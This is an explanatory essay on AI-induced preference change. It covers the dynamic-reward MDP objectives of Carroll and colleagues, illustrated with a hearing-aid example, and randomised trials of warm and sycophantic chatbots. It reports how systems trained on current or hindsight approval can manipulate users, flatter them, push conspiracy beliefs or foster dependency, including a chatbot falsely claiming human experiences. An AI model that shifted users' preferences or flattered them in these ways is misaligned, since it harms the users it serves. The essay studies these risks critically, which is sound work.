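This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from condition θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. Since the probability depends on a, the system can influence what the person wants next. The reward function for one condition can also score events that happen while the person is in another. For example, Ruth can say today how she feels about having full treble next year, even if by then she would have come to like it.

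The model assumes that the system has complete information about all the reward functions and how its actions change them. No real system has this information, but the problem arises in the model even with it, so it would remain even if Ruth's answers contained no noise.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) is normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions should count in choosing a policy.

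A simplified version of Ruth's case, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. In each period, her aid can provide either low gain or the full prescribed gain, and she scores the two settings as follows.

| | Low gain | Full gain |
|---|---|---|
| New listener | +2 | −1 |
| Adapted listener | 0 | +3 |

One period of full gain turns a new listener into an adapted one, and one period of low gain reverses the change. A period would have to be long, since adaptation to gain seems to take more than a year when it happens at all. The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy is permanent low gain by the new listener's preferences but permanent full gain by the adapted listener's.

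### Scoring by current, initial or final preferences

It seems natural to score each period by the preferences Ruth has at the time, since she is the one listening. Over H periods, constant low gain earns 2H. Constant full gain earns −1 in the first period and +3 in each of the others:

−1 + 3(H − 1) = 3H − 4

The two policies tie at four periods, with 8 points each, and full gain scores higher over any longer time. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained to maximise long-run engagement roughly follow this rule, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. The problem with the rule is that it rewards the system for making users easier to please.

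The total also assumes that a point from the new listener is worth the same as a point from the adapted one. Suppose the adapted listener used a narrower scale and scored the two settings 0 and +1.5. The total for full gain would then be 1.5H − 2.5, which is always less than 2H, although she would still prefer full gain to low gain. In a starker example from Carroll and colleagues, a person at first scores inaction 5 and influence 0. After being influenced, she scores them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction both before and after, but a system that maximises her current scores will influence her anyway, because she then scores both options higher.

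Even with a common scale, adding the scores is questionable. Parfit (1986), in *Comments*, holds that compensating for a burden at one stage of a life with a benefit at another is as problematic as compensating for one person's burden with a benefit to someone else. On that view, the adapted listener's +3 doesn't simply cancel the new listener's −1. This concern may be excessive when the burden is a few months of paper sounding sharp, but it matters more when a person's politics or religion changes.

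Scoring every period by Ruth's initial preferences gives full gain −H and low gain 2H, so low gain always scores higher. A developer follows roughly this rule when they learn a user's reward function once and then train a system to maximise it over many interactions. The system gets no reward for making the user easier to please, but it can keep her preferences from changing. Ruth would stay at low gain permanently, and asking her again each year wouldn't help, because low gain would keep her a new listener and she would give the same answer. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who approves of his own unhealthy thinking, and keeps encouraging that thinking after he would otherwise have begun to doubt it.

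Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will urge him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per period when scored by the preferences he then has.

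Final preferences give the opposite result for Ruth. If she ends as an adapted listener, she looks back and scores every period of full gain +3, for a total of 3H. If she ends as a new listener, she scores every period of low gain +2, for a total of 2H. Full gain therefore scores higher even over a single period. People often judge better in hindsight, but this rule ignores every objection they made along the way. Carroll and colleagues think this rule resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. In that training, an answer that wins approval by flattering or misleading the reader earns the same reward as one that deserves approval.

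### Five other objectives

A myopic aid, which is designed around only Ruth's immediate response, would give her low gain if she were a new listener and full gain if she had already adapted, so the result would depend entirely on her starting point. A myopic system can also still influence users in harmful ways, such as through clickbait.

A developer could instead treat one reward function as correct, such as the one that captures what Ruth would want if she were calm and knew everything relevant. But nobody can put her in that condition to find out, and choosing the correct reward function is the decision the formalism was meant to help with. Serving the chosen preferences could also lead her to abandon them, as in the poet's case.

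Two of the objectives use the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. The "natural shifts" objective, an idea from Carroll's earlier work on recommenders, scores outcomes by those preferences. It allows people to change, but gives no credit for helping them change in ways they would not have managed alone. It can still push the poet into poetry. A stricter version maximises current scores but rules out any policy that changes how preferences would have developed without the system. This constraint would prevent manipulation, but it would also prevent most teaching and therapy.

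Carroll and colleagues' last proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only if the policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that no other policy beats under one reward function without doing worse under another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst outcome whether still undecided, a cook or a teacher, so the system may encourage either career.

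Ruth's two selves agree on much less. If inaction means low gain, her new-listener self rejects every period of full gain, and the aid may never try it. ParetoUD also gives a veto to selves who could exist only if the system manipulated the person. These vetoes make the method safe, but an aid that may do nothing new is not much use to someone who came for help.

Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples to show that each objective can fail. The examples don't show how often such failures would happen in practice.

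### How the planning horizon changes the answer

When each period is scored by Ruth's current preferences, the best setting depends on how many periods the system plans for, a number that an engineer may have chosen for convenience. Low gain scores higher over three periods, by 6 points to 5, but full gain scores higher over 12, by 32 to 24. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If influencing the person leads to a higher long-run average score, a system that maximises current scores will influence them when its planning horizon is long enough.

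A short horizon can prevent some influence, because a system never trained over more than five steps cannot learn a ten-step strategy for changing someone's mind. It can also remove the incentive to influence people when doing so lowers the system's reward at first and raises it only after the horizon ends. But a short horizon also hides later harms. Clickbait looks good when judged by one click but bad when judged over a year, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a system discover how to make people addicted.

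It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a video site always shows the clip it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session, and retrains its predictions on the results. Each decision looks myopic because the software picks one clip and makes no explicit plan. But the predictions depend on what the site will show next, so if they are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads the site to the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

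### The same numbers, opposite judgements

In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores doing nothing at +10 and exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores doing nothing at −100 and exposure at +100. If the system stops exposing him, he returns to his initial preferences after one period.

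By current preferences, constant exposure scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H, so exposure scores higher from the third period on. As in Ruth's case, the person is worse off at first, but then his preferences change and he is glad they did. Most people would say the system should leave Bob alone, yet many would let Ruth's audiologist try full gain.

Carroll and colleagues use a third case to show that the formalism can't rely on the size of the initial objection to separate such cases, even though Ruth's numbers differ from Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but it gives her energy, and then she wants to be nudged in future even when she is tired. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so no rule based only on these numbers can make the system nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

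Someone could object that the model is incomplete, and that a good description of Bob would include whatever makes his conversion objectionable. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that developers could elicit and encode all of it for a system used in thousands of situations. Developers would also need to know what to look for, and although the formalism reveals that something is missing, it doesn't specify what should be added.

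In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) recommends that people facing choices that may change their values take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves, but this doesn't fill the gap either. He wrote the book after a long struggle over whether to adopt a child, when his present values might have favoured staying childless and his values as a parent might have favoured adopting.

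In a simple version of Ruth's case, let w be the weight on the new listener's scores and 1 − w the weight on the adapted listener's. Each period of full gain is then worth 3 − 4w, and each period of low gain is worth 2w. Equal weights produce a tie, so a slightly higher weight on either self determines the choice. In Bob's case, equal weights give exposure a score of 0 and the alternative −45, and preventing exposure requires giving his present self about 65% of the weight. One can give less weight to a self that a machine produced by feeding him falsehoods, but that judgement depends on how the self came about, which the scores don't record.

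### What might separate Ruth from Bob

Ruth could consent in advance, for example by telling her audiologist at the fitting to leave the gain at the full target for three months, even if she complains, and then to ask her again what she prefers. Bob would refuse any such arrangement. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score settings and events, so they can only indirectly represent a person's wishes about how her own preferences should change.

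Consent is harder to interpret when people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and help her order some. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argues that a person's identity over time consists in psychological and physical connections that come in degrees, and that past commitments bind less as these connections weaken. On this view, a request Alice made this morning should count for more than one she made ten years ago. But if the system changes Bob enough, his earlier refusal would also count for less.

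Consent may be uninformed as well. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values. She argues that people cannot choose such experiences rationally in the usual way, because the experience changes the values they would use to choose. Ruth doesn't know what a year of full treble would be like. But getting used to a hearing aid is a small change compared with becoming a parent, one of Paul's examples, and Ruth can try full treble for a week before agreeing to three months.

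A person's later endorsement is a less helpful guide. Defenders of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, have proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about nudges that change a person's values. Pettigrew explains that the person may then approve of the nudge only because of that change. Bob the conspiracy theorist endorses his conversion as strongly as Ruth endorses full gain after she adapts.

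Elster's *Sour Grapes*, which predates the debate about nudges, discusses the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they were sour. If people's preferences adapt without limit, any outcome will satisfy them, so the goal of satisfying them gives no guidance. And the fox would still have been better off with the grapes. A hearing aid wearer who has grown used to too little treble, and no longer misses what she doesn't hear, is in much the same position.

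Ruth might also deliberately get used to full gain because she wants to follow her grandchildren's voices. Philosophers call this character planning and distinguish it from the fox's unconscious adjustment. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that only character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences. By this standard, a wearer who still wants to hear soft voices but has come to dislike the treble that carries them has incoherent preferences. The standard is less useful against a skilled persuader, who could change all of Bob's other preferences to fit his new beliefs.

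Pettigrew proposes a stronger test for nudges, under which the person has to approve both before and after. Bob's conversion fails this test. Full gain can pass even though the new listener scores it −1, because Pettigrew distinguishes a person's present tastes from her overall judgement, which can give some weight to the tastes she will have later. Ruth may dislike full gain today and still think it worth trying. This makes the test more permissive than ParetoUD, which uses only her scores for the settings. To apply it, the system has to ask her about more than how the aid sounds.

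In the formalism, Ruth's and Bob's changes are equally reversible, because both people return to their old selves after one period. In practice, the two cases could differ greatly. An audiologist can restore an old gain setting in seconds, while Bob may have quarrelled with his family by the time he changes his mind. But the ability to undo a change offers little protection if the changed person no longer wants to use it. A volume control won't help a wearer who has forgotten that there was more to hear, and in the experiment on X, turning off the algorithm did not undo its political effect.

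Benefit can be measured independently of either self's approval. Ruth's audiologist can check whether full gain lets her understand more soft speech. For Bob, the obvious measure is whether his beliefs have become less accurate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a test for AI systems in general. A system should not increase the expected amount of factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Bob's conversion would fail this test because his new preference rests on falsehoods, and Ruth's adaptation would pass.

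This is probably the best way to tell the two apart, but it covers only matters of fact. The poet knows well what poetry involves, and no test of accuracy can determine whether he should give up his ambition for a more comfortable life. Even for Ruth, a speech test measures only one of the things she cares about. If she would gladly miss a few words for a quieter kitchen, a better score doesn't prove that she is better off.

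A hearing aid fitting can meet all of these conditions together. Ruth can agree to a trial, and the audiologist can reverse it and use a speech test to check whether she gained anything. A system that recommends political videos would have trouble meeting even the first condition, consent, since few users have agreed to let it change their politics.

### The objection of paternalism

Suppose the audiologist keeps Ruth at full gain without asking, because he expects her to like it eventually. She could fairly complain that he is overriding the preference she has now for one she may never have, since the evidence that new wearers come to want more gain is mixed. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that philosophers have written a lot about how changing preferences affect rational choice but hardly anything about how they affect autonomy.

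One reply is that leaving Ruth alone is not neutral, because low gain also shapes what she gets used to. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that AI systems cannot avoid influencing preferences. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the designer may pick whichever influence he likes. If every setting will affect what Ruth wants, she has all the more reason to have a say in which one is used.

Another reply is that always obeying a person's present preferences neglects the interests of her later self, who will live with the consequences. This is convincing in Alice's case because, whatever the assistant does, she will have a later self with a body to look after. It is weaker in Ruth's case because the adapted listener will exist only if the aid provides full gain. If the aid provides low gain, nobody will have that listener's preferences, so they can't be frustrated. A better argument for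 full gain is that Ruth already wants to follow conversations.

Kanwal and Tran also point to addiction, discrimination and violence as cases where leaving people's preferences on their existing course may do harm. Intervening can then give a person more control over her life. The argument is strong for someone who wants to stop gambling and can't. But people can easily apply it too broadly, since almost anyone who disapproves of another person's tastes can call them damaging.

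Giving the person a say in the process answers the objection better than any of these arguments. An audiologist who proposes a three-month trial, explains why and lets Ruth end it early is trying to persuade her without overriding her. Leaving the decision with her may sometimes mean accepting a choice he thinks is bad for her. He would have more reason to resist that choice if she had asked him beforehand to hold her to the plan.

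All this assumes that whoever overrides a user's preferences means well. Carroll and colleagues point out that even a developer who cared only about users' welfare would not know how to avoid unwanted influence while keeping the system useful, and that real developers have commercial interests too. If a rule lets systems change people for their own good, a company that profits from the change could use that rule too.

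### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran suggest that developers stop looking for the one correct reward function and put limits on influence instead. A system would still try to improve the user's well-being, estimated from behaviour and feedback, but only with policies that stay within certain constraints. The most concrete constraint is "bounded influence". It compares the system's policy, π, with a baseline policy, π₀, such as minimal intervention. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences expected under π and those expected under π₀. The system must then satisfy

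Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is the total influence allowed over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change.

Suppose that under the baseline Ruth's preferred gain would stay 6 dB below target. A new policy raises it by 1 dB a month for four months, and it then stays 2 dB below target. The monthly distances from the baseline are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and so on, which add up to 42 after one year and 90 after two. Because the sum keeps growing after her preference stops changing, B has to grow with the length of the period or it will rule out any lasting change, even a small and welcome one.

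The problem with the other limit is that, as written, δ restricts how far Ruth's preference may ever be from the baseline, but not how fast it may move. If δ is 3 dB, the policy exceeds the limit in the fourth month. A policy that moved her preference at a tenth of the speed would also exceed it eventually, while one that moved her preference by 3 dB overnight and then stopped would comply. To limit speed, the constraint would have to apply to the monthly change in Δ.

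The formula also compares average preferences. A system with an even chance of moving Ruth's preferred gain up or down by 4 dB would have a Δ of zero, since the two possibilities cancel out. For political opinions, the formula could fail to detect a system that pushes people towards opposite extremes. Comparing the whole range of likely preferences would reveal it. None of these problems rules out the approach. Kanwal and Tran offer the formalism as a sketch, leaving others to choose the distance measure and the limits, and have not tested it on users.

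Kanwal and Tran combine the limit on influence with a requirement that the person, looking back at the end, does not regret what happened. On its own, this requirement would have the same weakness as scoring by final preferences, since a system could manufacture the approval. The limit makes that harder, and the requirement rules out some changes that are small but unwelcome, so the combination is more promising than either part. Kanwal and Tran also consider ParetoUD too conservative because it always permits inaction. That is fair for cases like Ruth's, though ParetoUD does recommend action in Taylor's case.

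Other researchers worry about systems that change people too little. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards her actual values. Her values move a fraction α of the way towards that estimate, because she relies on the assistant, and a fraction w of the way towards the values that best suit current conditions. So far this resembles the two-speed model of Ruth and her aid, except that conditions also keep changing.

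Leave out social influence and random exploration, and suppose that the best-suited values move at a steady speed v. It follows from the equations that the user's values will trail behind them by

(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. With α at 0.3 and λ at 0.1, the lag is 4v/w. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.3, the lag is only 2v/w. An assistant that is slow to update its model of the user therefore makes the user lag further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in and recommend assistants that adapt more readily. The problem may go unnoticed because the user and the assistant agree.

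The model assumes that one set of values is best for current conditions and that moving towards it is useful, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting one's society can be a moral duty. Their assistant only follows its user, so it can hold her back but cannot lead her to new values. The model is therefore of little help with cases like Bob's, where adapting quickly would not protect him, because the system could change his views and then promptly learn the new ones.

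Bounded influence could in principle detect lock-in as well as manipulation. If Ruth's preference stays the same with the aid but would have changed without it, its distance from the baseline grows. A limit measured from her initial preferences would not detect this.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses "bounded personalization" differently, for a proposal that chatbots adapt to individual users within safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules limit what a system may do when a user asks, but they don't directly limit how much it may change what she asks for.

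### Choosing the baseline

Bounded influence and several of Carroll and colleagues' objectives depend on what would have happened if the system had not acted. For Ruth, inaction could mean no hearing aid, the manufacturer's low default or the full prescribed gain. The table shows the best constant setting for her under three of the objectives, first when inaction means low gain and then when it means full gain.

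| Objective | Inaction means low gain | Inaction means full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Low gain | Full gain, if H is more than 2 |
| Current preferences, with no influence allowed | Low gain | Full gain |
| ParetoUD | Low gain | Full gain |

In this example, the objectives mostly select whichever setting the designer has labelled as inaction. The same is true of bounded influence. An audiologist who provides the full prescription is changing Ruth's preference if inaction means low gain. But if inaction means the full prescription, an audiologist who turns the treble down to please her is interfering, because he prevents her from adapting as she otherwise would have.

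Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of baseline is sometimes arbitrary. In the clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a site ranked by readers' votes would probably show it by default. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, since lessons are meant to change pupils. This is sensible, but it brings back the original question, because anyone who chooses a human tutor as the standard must already have decided that the changes a good tutor produces are welcome.

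To avoid picking the baseline that makes the product look best, a designer could at least report a system's influence against several baselines and treat a change as uncontroversial only if it stays within the limit for all of them. In Ruth's case, the system could still make small adjustments, but large ones would require a conversation.

Even with an agreed baseline, researchers can only compare averages between groups of wearers, and an average shift of 1 dB could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a tenth of them shifted by 10 dB. For a widely used chatbot, it may also be hard to keep the comparison group free of the chatbot's influence, because people who don't use it talk to friends who do.

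## Randomised trials of how chatbots change what people want

Comparing groups who live with different versions of a hearing aid is slow and expensive, because every participant needs a fitting and several visits. Chatbot researchers can recruit thousands of people online, keep each person on one version for a month and ask them the same questions every day.

### A chatbot with five levels of warmth

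In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested "relationship-seeking" chatbots, which act as if they want to befriend the user. These chatbots joke, express emotions, share "personal" details and may claim to have had human experiences. The researchers controlled this behaviour by adjusting the model's internal activations.

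A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. Kirk and colleagues trained another list, v, using pairs of friendly and impersonal replies. Adding v to the activations at one layer made friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely:

new activations = old activations + λv

The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model (Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights anyone can download) behaved as usual. Adjusting λ gives finer control than written instructions, and users cannot easily override it by asking the chatbot to act like a close friend. In a calibration study, 297 people found that replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, without becoming less coherent.

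The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users whether or not they are right. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but some of the effects attributed to "warmth" may still come from the model agreeing with users more.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose each person's level of λ, whether they discussed emotional or political topics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

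### How the ratings changed over 20 sessions

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from participants finding the latter more engaging over time.

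Ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points on average between the two kinds and stayed stable all month, so participants had evidently not just grown tired of filling in the scales. Emotional conversations, like warm chatbots, were more appealing at first, but this advantage faded.

Engagingness peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and fell at full strength. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model was at about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

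Developers typically train chatbots on people's reactions to single conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. The trial supports this, since the warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4. But they were still ahead at the end, so the trial does not show that early ratings would lead developers to choose the wrong chatbot. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after about 12 more sessions, but nobody measured those, and such trends often level off. The overestimate matters most when a developer weighs a chatbot's appeal against possible harm, because an 11-point advantage could justify a risk that a 4-point advantage would not.

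### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking an experience, which is the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a long-time smoker may crave cigarettes he barely enjoys. Kirk and colleagues treated ratings of engagingness and likeability as measures of liking, and looked for signs that wanting was moving in the opposite direction to liking.

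At the end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship from AI in future. On a 100-point scale, those who had talked to relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to relationship-avoiding ones, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. Emotional conversations raised the score by 7.5 points compared with political ones. In the second trial, a single session made no detectable difference a month later.

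This is good evidence that the system caused the change, because each person received a version at random. The change would count as induced preference change if it lasted, but the researchers did not ask participants again after the final day.

The evidence from "separation distress" is weaker. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, slightly faster with the warm ones. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so they were then rating a permanent ending rather than a weekly one. The faster rise with the warm versions was also barely significant (p = 0.045).

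The researchers also measured behaviour by telling participants that the servers would shut down and offering them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time but earned no extra money. Forty-four percent accepted. Acceptance did not differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but these figures come from separate trials, and the researchers did not randomly assign people between them. Some of the difference could come from the kind of person who signs up for a month of conversations and finishes it.

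Kirk and colleagues estimated that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, a pattern they consider a possible sign of dependency. They calculate that one additional person shows it for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. This figure is shaky because the method counts only the direction of each trend, so a slight drop in liking counts the same as a large one, and the measure of wanting was the Friday question about sadness.

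The trial's nearest equivalent to Ruth's speech test was a set of standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and well-being. Warm chatbots changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, and the confidence intervals rule out effects larger than about 0.10 in either direction. Emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse among participants who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics. So the warm versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, with no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health over the month.

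### Choosing to talk to a person or an AI

Participants in the first trial did not choose to use a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people for their preference first. In two experiments with about 850 people each, participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. About two thirds preferred the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of preference. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The researchers instructed both the AIs and the human listeners to be supportive.

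People who had asked for the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation more than those who talked to a person. People who had wanted a person did not find the AI more empathetic or enjoyable than a human listener. However, the AI's replies scored as equally empathetic in an automated analysis whether or not the participant had chosen it. As with the decoy hearing aid fittings, expectations may have affected how people judged much the same product.

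Afterwards, participants said whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among people who had originally asked for a person. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence. It resembles the way the starting gain of a trainable hearing aid influences the gain the wearer ends up with.

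Among people who talked to the AI, the share who preferred it barely rose, from 68% before the conversation to 70% afterwards. Among those who talked to a person, the share who preferred the AI fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the gap between the groups afterwards therefore seems to come from people who had expected to prefer an AI and changed their minds after talking to a stranger. The before-and-after comparison is inexact because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger". The experiments also had no group that skipped the conversation, which would have shown how much answers change on their own.

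### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

A longer trial, run with OpenAI, tested whether preferences shift in everyday use. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants were asked who they would talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both an AI and a person. The table shows the results for the 981 people in the analysis.

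| Topics | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a person: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The non-personal group also used ChatGPT daily and answered the same questions twice, but their preferences hardly changed. Growing familiarity with the software therefore cannot explain the shift in the other two groups.

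The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 points in the open-ended group, although emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the first and about 10% in the second. Shi and colleagues' summary, that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal, is therefore a little too simple. A small amount of personal conversation may be enough to shift preferences, or people may be more impressed when they can choose when to raise a problem.

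The groups also differed at the start, even though people were assigned at random. Before the trial began, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between groups of roughly 330 people. The likelier cause is the loss of participants, as only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained after dropouts and exclusions. People who disliked discussing personal matters with software had more reason to leave the personal group than the others. The analysis adjusted for each person's initial answer, but those who stayed may also have been more open to persuasion.

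### New beliefs or new preferences

Suppose Ruth dreads the full prescribed treble, tries it and finds it milder than she had imagined. She now chooses a higher gain, but her taste in sound hasn't changed. She has only corrected a mistaken belief about how the aid would sound.

Much of what Shi and colleagues found could be learning of this kind. After five minutes with the AI, participants rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had wanted a person came to rate the AI as highly as those who had preferred the AI had rated it beforehand. People who had asked for a human listener and got one felt less supported than they had expected. They may all have wanted the same thing throughout, such as understanding without judgement, and changed their minds about where to find it.

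The researchers could partly test this by repeating a question they asked participants before the conversation, about how much emotional support, advice, confidentiality and freedom from judgement mattered in choosing a partner. If the answers stayed the same afterwards, changed beliefs would be the better explanation. If participants now cared less about some quality that only people offer, their preferences would have changed too.

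Some of the beliefs that chatbots encourage are doubtful. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with a relationship-seeking version raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points, and their belief that it is conscious by 5. When a chatbot claims to have lived through something similar to the user's experience, the claim is false, and the user may want its company partly because of that claim. Kanwal and Tran's proposed limit on factual error would count a change produced by such a falsehood against the system, but would allow a user to learn that an AI listens better than expected.

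### Agreement, personalisation and reliance

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 participants that varied how much a chatbot agreed with users, rather than how warm it was. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group had no assigned chatbot.

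Compared with the neutral group, people who had the agreeable version showed a smaller gap, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, between how inclined they were to ask close friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot. This difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like an immediate liking for one product than a taste that grew with use. The agreeable group was also less satisfied with its conversations with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70), although it spent no less time with them. This is a better sign that people's standards had changed.

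Unlike the appeal of warm chatbots, the feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, and it grew faster with the agreeable version. Kirk and colleagues instead found that perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points out of 100 each week. The two studies used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to say why their results differed. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles for a few minutes each, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. A quick comparison like this could lead a developer to release the agreeable version, but nobody asked those people again three weeks later.

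Early ratings can also be too low. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions used personal information from a survey or from earlier conversations, and one used none. Ratings of closeness, competence and usefulness all rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations per session, and personalisation did not significantly change the rate. But everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions five times.

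Ratings may also miss a change in what people are willing to do for themselves. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the exclusion rules could have left weaker participants in the AI group, because they could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers.

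The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone first. The gap in correct answers shrank, with people who had received help getting 71% right and the others 77%. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be due to chance. The evidence that brief help lowers later performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowers people's willingness to try. The tasks were also short, online and offered no reward for correct answers, so someone whose job depends on the result might persist longer.

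### Paid conversations and everyday use

Researchers paid the people in these trials to talk to a chatbot. This avoids a bias in everyday use, where bored users leave and the ratings from those who remain are misleadingly high. But people who have to talk to a chatbot every weekday may tire of it faster than people who talk when they feel like it, so the fading appeal of warm chatbots could be partly due to the tedium of the assignment. A fixed schedule also makes cravings harder to detect, because participants can't show them by coming back more often.

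Four weeks is also short. Adaptation to hearing aid gain seems to take more than a year, and if chatbots are similar, a four-week trial may capture the loss of novelty but miss slower changes. The main trials also used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o, which are well behind current models, and a more capable chatbot might stay engaging for longer.

Most of the outcomes are self-reported, and such reports may be inaccurate. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported spending clearly less time with AI than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records of 326 participants showed no significant difference. The records varied a lot and covered only one product, so the two-week group may really have cut back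 somewhat. But if people can misjudge how much they used a chatbot last week, their forecasts of whether they will seek AI companionship next year deserve even less trust.

Observational studies follow people for longer than trials but are worse at establishing causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year and linked sustained companionship with lower well-being. The link may arise because lonely people use such apps more. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants returned, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots, so a strong attachment is far from inevitable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

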